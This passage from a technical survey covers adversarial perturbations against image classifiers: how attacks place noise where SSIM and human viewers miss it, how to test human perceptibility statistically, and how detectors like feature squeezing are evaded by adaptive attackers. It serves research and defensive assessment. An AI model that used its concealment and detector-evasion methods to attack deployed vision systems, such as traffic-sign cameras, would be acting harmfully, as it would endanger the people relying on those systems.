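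Their attack classifies each pixel with a filter that responds to changes in brightness in any direction. A weak response means a smooth area. A strong response means texture if more than 40% of the surrounding pixels also respond strongly, and otherwise an edge. The attack then minimises

‖ M ⊙ (x − x′) ‖²

where the weight in M is 1 for smooth areas, 0.3 for edges and 0.5 for texture. A change in texture can therefore be twice as large as one in a smooth area at the same cost.

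They tested this loss on ResNet-50 with an attacker who saw only the predicted labels. After 12,000 queries, the median PSNR was 29.6 dB, almost the same as the 29.3 dB of an attack that minimised L2 distance. But the median SSIM was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the L2 attack. The amount of noise was nearly equal, so the difference in SSIM must come mainly from where the noise was in the image.

When Quan and colleagues used SSIM itself as the attack's objective, the images had visible patterns and a low PSNR. This may be because A/(A + v) levels off. In the ruined smooth window above, a little more noise energy lowers the score about 250 times less than the same amount did at first.

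*Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2019) puts noise where SSIM's gradient is small, which is mostly in textured areas. At each step, the attack picks 20 pixels at random from the 66% with the smallest gradient and shifts them by one grey level. It tries the shift in both directions and keeps the version that brings the model closer to the target answer.

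On a face recognition system with a minimum SSIM of 0.95, this attack succeeded on 94.2% of images. When it could choose from all pixels, the rate fell to 72%. The average SSIM of the successful images also fell, from 0.976 to 0.968, although their noise was slightly weaker by PSNR. A limit on mean SSIM therefore favored the attack that spread its noise less evenly.

The number of changed pixels is also a poor guide to visibility. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show an image in which an attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but each stands out as a bright or dark dot. Another attack changed 2.7% of the pixels in the same picture, and the changes are very hard to see. It gives each pixel its own limit:

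y = (1 + λσ) · x, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ

Here x is the original value, κ sets the overall strength, and σ depends on the local variation. To find σ, Croce and Hein take the standard deviation of the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, do the same with its two vertical neighbours, and use the square root of the smaller result. Suppose κ is 0.5 and a pixel has a value of 0.5. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.04, σ is 0.2 and the pixel can change by up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. In a uniform area, σ is zero and the pixel cannot change. These limits make the attack harder, and it succeeded on only 50% to 70% of images against standard models.

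Recent methods use a *just-noticeable-difference map*, which estimates how much each pixel can change before a person would notice. The map in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses local brightness and contrast, and allows larger changes in blue because the eye is less sensitive to them. *SEGA* (2025), an attack on models that rate image quality, uses such a map to remove noise where it would be visible. It also removes changes where the gradient is close to zero, since FGSM's sign function would change those pixels by the full allowed amount with almost no benefit to the attack.

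Dutta and Zhang apply the same idea to the position of a patch. Their attack, IAP, places the patch in a region that the classifier relies on and that has a lot of local variation. It then changes the three colour channels of each pixel together to avoid visible shifts in colour. In a test, 28 viewers correctly picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a version of PGD restricted to a patch. Viewers could also answer that both images looked clean, so the 4.2% does not mean that they did worse than guessing.

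Researchers disagree about whether to allow noise along edges. Quan and colleagues give edges the lowest weight, which allows the most noise there. Croce and Hein forbid changes along horizontal and vertical edges because they consider such changes easy to spot, and Dutta and Zhang also avoid those edges.

SSIM has a related problem near edges. A window that is half at level 60 and half at level 140 has a standard deviation of 40, so changes of 4 levels lower the score by only 0.005, as they would in real texture. But both halves are flat, and noise there may be easy to see. *Understanding SSIM* shows a picture with large errors everywhere, yet the score stays close to 1 along the edges.

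### Measures that do respond to concentration

To detect concentrated noise, an assessor needs a measure that gets worse when the same energy moves into fewer pixels. The table shows several measures for the two perturbations of the 100 smooth windows. A pixel's weighted change is the size of its change divided by the local standard deviation.

| Measure | 4 levels everywhere | 40 levels in one window |
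|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Whole-image SSIM | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Mean of the SSIM map | 0.87 | 0.991 |
| Lowest value in the SSIM map | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Variation in the SSIM map (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 4 | 40 |
| Average weighted change | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Largest weighted change | 0.8 | 8 |

The simplest control is the ordinary budget ε, which caps the change to each pixel. It rules out the change of 40 levels, and it also sets a minimum spread, because noise with an average squared change of m must cover at least m/ε² of the pixels. With m = 16 and ε = 8 levels, that is a quarter of the image. FGSM and PGD use this budget, so they already limit how concentrated their noise can be.

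The lowest value in the SSIM map shows when a single window is ruined, but one unusually smooth spot may also make it low. The average of the lowest 1% of values is more stable. A percentile reveals the damage only if its rank is smaller than the percentage of the image that is damaged. In the example, the 5th percentile is 1 for the concentrated noise, because 99 of the 100 windows are untouched.

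*A Comparative Study of Quality and Content-Based Spatial Pooling Strategies* (2018) explains that researchers focus on low percentiles because severe distortions dominate how people judge an image. It describes a version for SSIM that divides the lowest 6% of values by 4,000. That setting agreed best with human ratings, but it is unsuitable here because dividing by 4,000 makes scores of 0.9 and 0.1 almost equal, so the result barely depends on how badly the worst windows are damaged.

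Venkataramanan and colleagues describe another summary of the map, its standard deviation divided by its mean. This ratio detects uneven damage but is zero for any perfectly even damage, however severe, so it has to be used alongside the mean.

The perturbation sensitivity distance of Guo and colleagues takes texture into account by summing masking-weighted changes over all pixels. A change of 4 levels counts as 0.8 where the local standard deviation is 5 and as 0.1 where it is 40. (The printed formula uses the signed change, which would let positive and negative changes cancel, so an implementation should use the absolute change.) The distance discourages noise in smooth areas, but it does not discourage concentrating noise in a small area. In the table, the average weighted change is ten times lower for the ruined window.

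Limiting the largest weighted change solves both problems because it allows smaller changes in smooth areas than in textured ones. Croce and Hein's per-pixel limit follows a similar principle. An implementation needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in flat areas, and it should measure variation over a few neighbouring pixels so that an edge does not loosen the limit for the flat areas beside it.

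## Testing with people whether a perturbation can be seen

Khalid and colleagues call TrISec's perturbations imperceptible but do not describe any test with viewers. Authors use "imperceptible" for four different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What the viewer does | What to compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| The altered image looks identical to the original | Sees the labelled original and two candidates, one of them an exact copy, and picks the altered one | 50% correct, the result of pure guessing |
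| The altered image raises no suspicion on its own | Judges single images, some clean and some altered | How often viewers wrongly flag clean images |
| The altered image has the same quality | Rates images, or pairs of images, on a scale | Ratings of clean images, or of clean images paired with themselves |
| The object is still recognisable | Names the object | Answers for the clean image |

An image that nobody can tell from the original also passes the other three tests, but passing those three doesn't make a change invisible. For example, if an attacker turns a blue wall green, the photograph may look natural and sharp and show the same object, yet anyone who compares it with the original will see the difference at once.

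The labelled original matters when testing whether two pictures look identical. Without it, a viewer who sees a blue wall in one picture and a green wall in the other has to guess which colour the attacker changed. They would score about 50%, the same as if they couldn't tell the pictures apart.

A high score on the measure that an attack optimised cannot replace any of these tests. An attack that minimises 1 − SSIM searches for changes that barely affect SSIM, so a high score shows only that the search worked. Some of these changes are plainly visible, like the single ruined window that left the mean at 0.991. Similarly, an attack that limits SSIM will usually score better than FGSM on SSIM whether or not its images look cleaner. Scoring the images with a measure the attack did not use is better, but PSNR and SSIM both depend on the squared error, so they miss some of the same changes.

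### Comparing the altered image with the original

In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) perturb photographs of faces to stop others from training an image generator to imitate the person shown. They showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of original and perturbed photographs at each of three perturbation budgets, which gave 780 judgements per budget. The volunteers could answer that the first image was perturbed, that the second was, or that "both images are the same".

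The last column of the table estimates how often the volunteers saw the change, assuming that they chose correctly when they saw it and otherwise either answered "the same" or guessed. If the share of correct answers is c, the share of pairs in which they saw the change lies between 2c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and c.

| Budget | Correct answers | Pairs in which volunteers saw the change |
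|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% | 0% to 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 22% to 61% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 77% to 88% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that people could not see the perturbation at 4/255, because 35% of answers were correct, close to the one third expected from choosing at random among three answers. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so "the same" was always wrong, and the score expected from guessing depends on how often people chose it.

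| Behaviour | Right image | Wrong image | "The same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing and always answers "the same" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sees nothing and picks any of the three answers at random | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Sees nothing and always guesses one of the images | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sees the change in 35% of pairs and otherwise answers "the same" | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same share of correct answers, although one describes people who saw nothing and the other describes people who often saw the change. The rows differ in their share of wrong answers, because people who see nothing should pick the wrong image about as often as the right one.

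Xu and colleagues also report a z-score for each budget as further evidence, but it appears to be the same accuracy converted to another scale. For an accuracy of 35%, they report a z-score of −0.39, which matches the conversion under the normal distribution. A z-score of zero corresponds to 50% correct, so their two analyses assume different chance levels.

The patch study by Dutta and Zhang illustrates the same point. Viewers picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs. Random choice among the four possible answers, which included "both look clean" and "both look adversarial", would have picked it out in 25%, so viewers were evidently not choosing at random, and most must have taken both images for clean. This is fairly good evidence that the patches were hard to notice, especially as all the viewers had a background in machine learning. But half of each viewer's 20 pairs contained the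 much more obvious patches from PGD, which may have made images with faint patches look clean by comparison.

### Judging an image on its own

People who come across an altered photograph online usually have no original to compare it with. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduces an attack on models that take both images and text, tested this situation by asking participants to label 25 perturbed and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". They correctly identified 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

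These rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, the share of clean images that people also flag. If participants flagged 42% of the clean images too, they could not tell the two groups apart. If they flagged only 10%, they could often see the perturbation. Researchers combine the two rates in a sensitivity index,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into the matching point on the normal distribution. With a hit rate of 42%, d′ is 0 for a false-alarm rate of 42% and about 1.1 for a rate of 10%. In this study, accuracy on clean images was lower at 8/255 than at 16/255. People therefore caught fewer perturbed images at the smaller budget while raising more false alarms, and both changes suggest that the perturbation was harder to see.

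A second experiment in the same paper ranks four attacks by how perturbed their images look, but it cannot show whether people see the perturbations at all. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were. Participants selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to select half the images, these rates would average 50% even if all 40 images were visibly damaged.

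Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people noticed perturbations in images. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected those with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 at a "semi-consistent rate".

### SCOOTER: six attacks without a pixel budget

The most carefully designed of these studies tested "unrestricted" attacks, which recolour or redraw parts of an image instead of adding weak noise. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) collected 34,600 ratings from 346 people. Each person rated 50 clean and 50 altered ImageNet photographs, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The software chose the images at random for each person, so few people saw both versions of the same photograph.

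To call an attack imperceptible, Fazlija and colleagues had to show that the average ratings of clean and altered images differed by less than 0.2 points. They based this threshold on how much the average rating of clean images varied in simulations that drew repeatedly from their first three experiments. All six attacks failed this test by a wide margin.

| Attack | Type | People | Clean images | Altered images | Difference | Success against the model |
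|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 74 | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 50 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 50 | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 50 | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 43% |

Even the smallest difference, for AdvPP, is more than five times the margin. The attack that fooled the model most often was also the easiest for people to spot. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained network, which may have forced them to make larger changes than an undefended one would have. The results provide little evidence about weak noise like TrISec's, but they contradict earlier papers that called the tested attacks imperceptible.

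The average rating of clean images also varied between experiments. It was between 0.92 and 1.03 in four experiments but only 0.59 when the altered images came from AdvPP. AdvPP's changes were harder to spot, which apparently made people suspicious of every image. An assessor should therefore compare altered images with clean ones from the same session, not with a fixed score or one from an earlier study.

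Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images. Rating every image from one attack would cost at most about $5, compared with £215 for a study with 50 people. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to about 90% of the images from four attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while people's was −0.52. A model can help reject obvious failures before a study with people, but a positive rating from it is not evidence that people would miss the change.

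### Rating quality against a clean baseline

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked networks that detect faked faces. Following Mopuri and colleagues, they made universal perturbations without training data by increasing the network's internal activations. They also made a separate perturbation for each image from its gradient. They limited the size of both kinds to 2.5, presumably in grey levels, which would be a quarter of the usual 10/255 for universal perturbations on ImageNet.

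A website collected 39,680 ratings from 775 people, who judged how much worse a noisy image looked than its clean version. The best score was 5. Some pairs contained the same clean image twice. In the table, RMSE is the typical size of the change per pixel.

| Second image in the pair | RMSE | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same clean image | 0 | 4.49 |
| Uniform random noise | 2.17 | 4.39 |
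| Universal perturbation | 2.05 to 2.16 | 4.21 |
| Perturbation made for that image | 1.27 to 1.50 | 3.45 |

People gave identical images an average of 4.49, not 5. Without that baseline, a rating of 4.21 would look considerably worse than it is.

It would be fairer to say that the universal perturbations reduced quality slightly than to call them "visually negligible", as Huang and colleagues do. Their average rating was 0.28 points below the baseline, nearly three times the gap for random noise of similar strength. If the ratings were divided evenly among the four conditions, each average comes from about 9,900 of them, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It would also fall outside SCOOTER's margin of 0.2, although participants answered different questions on the two five-point scales.

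The perturbations made for individual images had the lowest RMSE, but people rated them by far the worst. Huang and colleagues attribute this to distortions concentrated in small areas. A measure that averages the error over the whole image can therefore rank perturbations in the opposite order from people.

### Recognising the object

An image can be visibly noisy and still show a recognisable dog. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test of whether people can recognise what an image shows. A participant sees one image and chooses one of ten class names or a button marked "Cannot tell".

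The extra button separates recognition from lucky guesses. Suppose a person recognises 30% of the images and has to guess the rest. With ten classes, about one guess in ten is right, so the person scores about 37%. If they press the button whenever they are unsure, they score 30%. This works only if people use the button honestly, so a study should report how often they chose it.

Keeping an image recognizable is a much weaker requirement than keeping the perturbation invisible. Hameed and György judged from their own example images that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough for recognition, far below TrISec's limit of 0.99.

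### How well do measures agree with people?

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) compared fifteen quality measures and three norms with human ratings. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 × 299 pixels and perturbed each with six attacks at five strengths, which gave 360 altered images. In a laboratory, eighteen people rated every image from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). They saw each image beside its original, which they knew was always on the left.

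The table shows some of the results. Pearson's correlation shows how closely the similarity measure agrees with the ratings after a curve is fitted between them. The rank correlation depends only on how similarly the measure and the ratings order the images.

| Measure | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
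| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that quality measures are a better choice. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, which ties with PSNR for second place by rank correlation, ahead of SSIM. For images of equal size, PSNR is L2 on a logarithmic scale, so the two always rank images in the same order and have the same rank correlation. Their Pearson correlations differ because the fitted curve suits one scale better than the other.

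The perturbations in the experiment ranged from invisible to extremely strong, and almost any measure can tell a clean-looking image from a ruined one. These high correlations therefore don't show whether a measure works near the point where people begin to notice a change, which is much harder and is what an assessor needs to know. The experiment also included no pairs of identical images, so it doesn't show how often people report damage that isn't there.

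In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues got a very different result when they compared 15 full-reference measures with people's ratings of individual images, separately for each attack. Even for the best measure overall, TOPIQ, the rank correlation was rarely above 0.3, and it was close to zero for three of the six attacks. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Fezza and colleagues compared widely varying amounts of noise, and their viewers saw the original beside the altered image. The SCOOTER images had changes in colour and shape, and people judged them without the original. Without the original to compare against, people can find a large change natural and a smaller one obviously wrong.

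L∞'s low score shows that it is a poor guide to whether people can see a change, but it can still be useful for keeping the object recognisable. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) favours it over other norms for research on adversarial examples, as the one that best ensures that an image keeps its class. In one comparison of handwritten digits, a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart by L2. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4, yet a person can usually still read it. By L∞, the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, while the noisy digit is only 0.3 from the original.

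According to Hameed and György's summary, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued more generally in 2018 that a small L0, L2 or L∞ distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can change many values a great deal while the picture looks the same, and a perturbation with a small norm can still destroy the content, as with the handwritten 3 that became unreadable under the elastic net attack. Sharif and colleagues also found that perceptual measures such as SSIM handle shifts and rotations poorly, so people still need to judge the images when SSIM replaces a norm.

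### Is there an SSIM value below which people notice?

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Embedding*, hide a message in pictures by perturbing the pictures until a classifier's outputs encode the message. They cite a study for the claim that people cannot perceive a perturbation with an SSIM loss below 4% (an SSIM above 0.96), and that some people begin to notice at losses between 4% and 8%.

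*Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm* (Flynn, Ward and colleagues, 2013) reports a pilot experiment, run over the web, to find the SSIM at which people begin to see distortions. A web experiment gives researchers little control over the screen or the viewing distance, and a pilot is a weak basis for a general limit. Ghamizi and colleagues applied its threshold to 32 × 32 pixel images without testing it on viewers. Their own images had average losses of 9.0% for one message and 6.0% for another, so even by this standard some people might have noticed the distortions.

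Hameed and György wrote that changes were not truly imperceptible in CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more. They based this on their own inspection of the images, knowing which ones they had attacked, rather than on a study with independent viewers.

The two findings can both be correct, because the same SSIM can correspond to very different amounts of visible noise. The formula for uncorrelated noise, SSIM = A/(A + v), gives the noise that a 4% loss allows in a window:

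| Standard deviation of the window | Noise at an SSIM of 0.96 |
|---|---|
| 5 grey levels (smooth) | 2.1 levels |
| 20 grey levels | 6.0 levels |
| 40 grey levels (strong texture) | 11.7 levels |

These figures apply to evenly spread noise. A mean loss of 4% could also come from one completely ruined window in 25, which people would probably notice immediately.

Magnification also affects whether people can see a perturbation, but it doesn't change the SSIM score, which a program computes from the image files. In the laboratory of Fezza and colleagues, viewers sat at a distance of about seven times the picture's height, where a picture fills about 8 degrees of the vertical field of view. An image with 299 rows of pixels then has about 37 rows per degree, while one with 32 rows, enlarged to the same height, has only 4. Noise that alternates from row to row would repeat about 18 times per degree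 in the 299-row image and twice per degree in the 32-row image. The eye is much more sensitive to the coarser pattern, so noise that would be hard to see in an ordinary photograph can be visible in an enlarged 32 × 32 image.

An assessor can measure a visibility threshold for the images and display being assessed instead of adopting a published one. In a thesis on image compression, Allen used the method of constant stimuli, in which viewers judge a fixed set of distortion levels many times in random order. The threshold is the level they detect in a chosen share of trials. Allen also classified the scenes by properties that affect how visible compression is, so that the test images would vary in difficulty.

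### A procedure for testing identical pairs

The following procedure tests the strictest claim, that the altered image looks identical to the original:

1. Draw the images at random from all those on which the attack succeeded, and include smooth, textured and mixed scenes. Hand-picked examples are likely to make the attack look better than it is. Save every image as an 8-bit file without lossy compression, and check that the saved version still fools the model.
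2. Fix the display. Show all images at one magnification, and record the screen and the viewing distance. Enlarge small images by a whole number without smoothing, as *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* does when it shows 32 × 32 images at 256 × 256. In a web study, exclude phones and stop the browser from resizing the pictures.
3. Choose the exposure time. Allow unlimited time if the claim is that nobody can see the difference. If it concerns a quick glance, such as a driver's, test a short exposure separately.
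4. Check each observer's eyesight and colour vision, and give them practice trials with clearly visible perturbations so that they know what to look for.
5. Show the labelled original with an exact copy and the altered version, in random positions. Ask which of the two differs from the original, and require an answer even if the observer has to guess.
6. Mix in catch trials with obvious perturbations to detect people who are not paying attention. Decide beforehand how many errors will exclude someone.
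7. Analyse the results for each observer and each image as well as the overall average.

SCOOTER's first experiment shows how many people the checks in steps 4 and 6 can exclude. Only 74 of the 128 people invited produced usable results. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, 16 failed a test of whether they understood the task, and five failed at least two of the six attention checks. The other 16 dropped out or had technical problems.

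Response times can also reveal careless answers. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) asked people whether ambiguous pictures showed, for example, a duck or a rabbit. It excluded answers that took less than 150 milliseconds or more than 5 seconds. The upper limit would be unsuitable for a test with unlimited viewing time, since careful observers may need longer. The study had only 20 people for each type of picture but gave each of them 300 trials, enough to measure individual differences.

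Catch trials that show two identical copies are useful in rating tests, where they provide a baseline such as the 4.49 reported by Huang and colleagues. In a forced-choice test, these trials have no correct answer, but they can show whether participants favor one side of the screen.

Because observers have to guess when they see nothing, a score of 50% means no detection. If they see the change in a share d of the trials and guess in the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

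p = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2p − 1

A score of 55% therefore means observers saw the change in about 10% of the trials, and a score of 75% means they saw it in half.

### Why a non-significant result does not prove invisibility

If ten people judge four pairs each and really see the change in one pair out of five, their expected score is 60%. To score significantly above 50% in a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, they need at least 26 correct answers out of 40. They would fall short about two times in three, and the researcher would then find no significant evidence that they could see the changes.

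A result of 22 correct answers out of 40, or 55%, would be typical of such a study. It is consistent with pure guessing, but also with a true score as high as about 68%, which would mean that people saw the change more than a third of the time. Smaller studies are more likely to give a non-significant result, so a researcher who treats such a result as proof that the change is invisible benefits from testing too few people.

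To support a claim of invisibility, the researcher has to reverse the question. They first choose the highest score that would still count as practically invisible, such as 55%, and then test whether the true score is below it. If people are in fact guessing, the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of success at the one-sided 5% level is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 620

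Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution for the 5% level and the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a single guess. With 620 trials, the test succeeds if there are no more than 320 correct answers, or 51.6%. The required number rises quickly with a stricter limit:

| Highest acceptable score | Trials in which people see the change | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 155 |
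| 55% | 10% | 620 |
| 52.5% | 5% | 2,470 |

Xu and colleagues collected 780 judgements at each budget. That would have been enough for the 55% limit if the volunteers had been required to choose one of the two images and the judgements had been independent.

Fazlija and colleagues compare ratings of clean and altered images using two one-sided tests. The ratings count as equivalent only if one test shows that clean images score less than 0.2 points above altered ones and the other shows that they score less than 0.2 points below.

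All these trial numbers hold only if answers are independent, but answers from the same person are usually related because some people have sharper eyes or try harder. A common correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With 31 trials per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.5, so a study that needed 620 trials from 20 people now needs 1,550 trials from 50 people. Answers about the same image are related too, so more viewers cannot make up for very few images. Fazlija and colleagues account for such differences with a mixed-effects model, a form of regression suited to repeated ratings.

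An average can also hide one observer who sees the perturbation clearly. If 19 people guess and one is right 90% of the time, the group's expected score is 52%, well below the 55% limit. Someone who answers 28 of 31 trials correctly is almost certainly not guessing, since the probability of doing so well by luck is about two in a million. The researcher should retest that person with new images. If the result holds, at least one person can see the perturbation, even though most viewers may miss it.

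## Using similarity checks and other defences

Khalid and colleagues wanted high correlation and SSIM scores to hide the noise from people, but also because they expected some systems to screen their inputs with the same two measures. They argued that TrISec would pass such a check, though sufficiently weak FGSM noise should pass it too. But both measures require the clean original. In the attack the researchers describe, the noise is already in the image when it reaches the classifier, so the defender, unlike the attacker, has no clean version to compare it with.

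### Where a clean original could come from

If a picture archive keeps a master copy of every file and other copies are supposed to be identical to it, a checksum can detect a change of even one grey level, so the defender doesn't need a similarity score. Similarity scores are useful when copies may differ for harmless reasons, such as compression by a website, or when the defender is looking for copies of a protected photograph among new uploads.

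A second camera records the same scene from a slightly different position, and near and far objects shift by different amounts between the two pictures, so comparing the classifier's labels for the two pictures is easier than comparing their pixels. Either comparison helps only if the attacker alters only one feed. If someone sticks a printed pattern on a sign, both cameras will record it.

A similarity check could also use an earlier video frame as its reference, but the scene changes between frames. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a camera recording 30 frames per second, moves half a metre between frames. If a sign 20 metres ahead is 100 pixels wide in one frame, it is almost 103 pixels wide in the next, and its edges have moved outward by more than one pixel. If an attacker alters every frame, the reference is altered too.

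The table uses the earlier formulas to compare harmless changes with attack noise. It assumes an image with a standard deviation of 60 grey levels overall and 20 within each window. For movement, it also assumes a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels in a window.

| Change | Correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel of movement | 0.989 | 0.907 |
| Compression error of 4 grey levels | 0.998 | 0.982 |
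| Attack noise of 2 grey levels | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Attack noise of 8 grey levels | 0.991 | 0.931 |

All four changes pass TrISec's correlation limit of 0.95. The SSIM limit of 0.99 would raise false alarms for both movement and compression but let the weaker attack pass. Relaxing it enough to accept one pixel of movement would let the stronger attack pass as well. Aligning the frames first, as PASS does, would help with a flat sign but less with the scene around it.

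An ordinary camera feed has no clean original to compare it with, because each frame is the only record of its moment. If the camera cryptographically signed every frame, the recipient could detect later tampering without a similarity measure.

An online service can compare each input with earlier inputs from the same customer. Attackers without the model's weights often have to send many slightly different versions of one image, so a run of nearly identical inputs is suspicious. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade such checks succeeded against its version of the check only by adding a lot of noise. The check does not stop attackers who have the weights, because they can compute the perturbation on their own computer and send a single image.

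### Comparing the model's answers on a filtered copy

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a check that needs only the input itself. Many perturbations depend on precise pixel values, so mild filtering can remove their effect while leaving the picture recognisable. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record the class probabilities.
2. Make filtered copies. One filter reduces the number of brightness levels, for example from 256 to 32. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood.
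3. Run each copy through the network. Add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the unfiltered image, which gives a score between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image if the highest score is above a threshold.

Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.95 for "60 km/h" and 0.05 for "stop", but gives the filtered copy 0.10 and 0.90. The score is the sum of the two differences, 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7. A defender using the ImageNet threshold of about 1.21 would reject this image. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, aiming for false alarms on no more than 5% of them.

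The check looked strong in early tests. It caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, against eleven attacks whose designers did not know about it. The false-alarm rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a rate of 8.3% would mean about 9,000 false alarms an hour.

The check was worst at catching FGSM, detecting 21% of its images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. It caught at least 91% of the images from each version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which usually makes smaller changes. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters can undo small perturbations but not large ones. Less visible noise can therefore be easier to detect, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a screen based on correlation and SSIM. This check might easily detect TrISec's final noise, which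 is about one grey level, but that would have to be tested.

Later evaluations used attackers who knew about the defence. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, looked for images that the network would misclassify both with and without filtering. They succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tested, with a typical change of less than 3 grey levels. The attacked images had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for clean ones, so a stricter threshold would have rejected many clean images too. They also defeated a combination of three other detectors, with the average L2 size of the perturbation rising only from 0.11 to 0.18.

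Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST network, with a threshold about 100 times stricter than the one He and colleagues used. The attack succeeded 68% of the time, but this fell to 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. Handwritten digits are a favourable case, though, because they are almost black and white already, so a filter that turns every pixel black or white barely alters them. The same filter ruins photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it caught only 1.3% of the successful attacks on its own.

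Other detectors have also failed. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods, and a later evaluation broke all thirteen defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Newer work such as *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, takes this into account by including attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together. An assessor should give little weight to a detection rate measured only against attackers who did not know about the detector.

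### Similar distortion, different detection rates

Similarity scores also poorly predict whether a detector will catch an attack. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 images and measured the distortion with twelve metrics, including a spatial correlation coefficient and the universal quality index, which is SSIM without its constants. They then tested the images with the filtered-copy check and with MagNet, a detector that rebuilds each image with a separate network and measures how much it changes.

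When attacks were clustered by distortion, FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD largely fell into the same clusters. Yet on one network, the filtered-copy check caught 4% of the FGSM images, 65% of those from the basic iterative method and 100% of those from PGD. This comparison is rough because the attacks differed in strength, with a largest budget of 0.01 for FGSM and 10 for PGD.

Puccetti and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the twelve measures whether a detector would catch an image. They trained it on images from one attack and tested it on images from another. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance. When they trained the program on FGSM and tested it on the basic iterative method, it scored 0.50 on one network but only 0.004 on the other. The best score for any pair of attacks was 0.70, and most were below 0.3. To find out whether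 a detector catches TrISec, an assessor therefore has to run the detector on TrISec's images, even if there are results for another attack with the same correlation and SSIM.

### Attacks on the similarity measures

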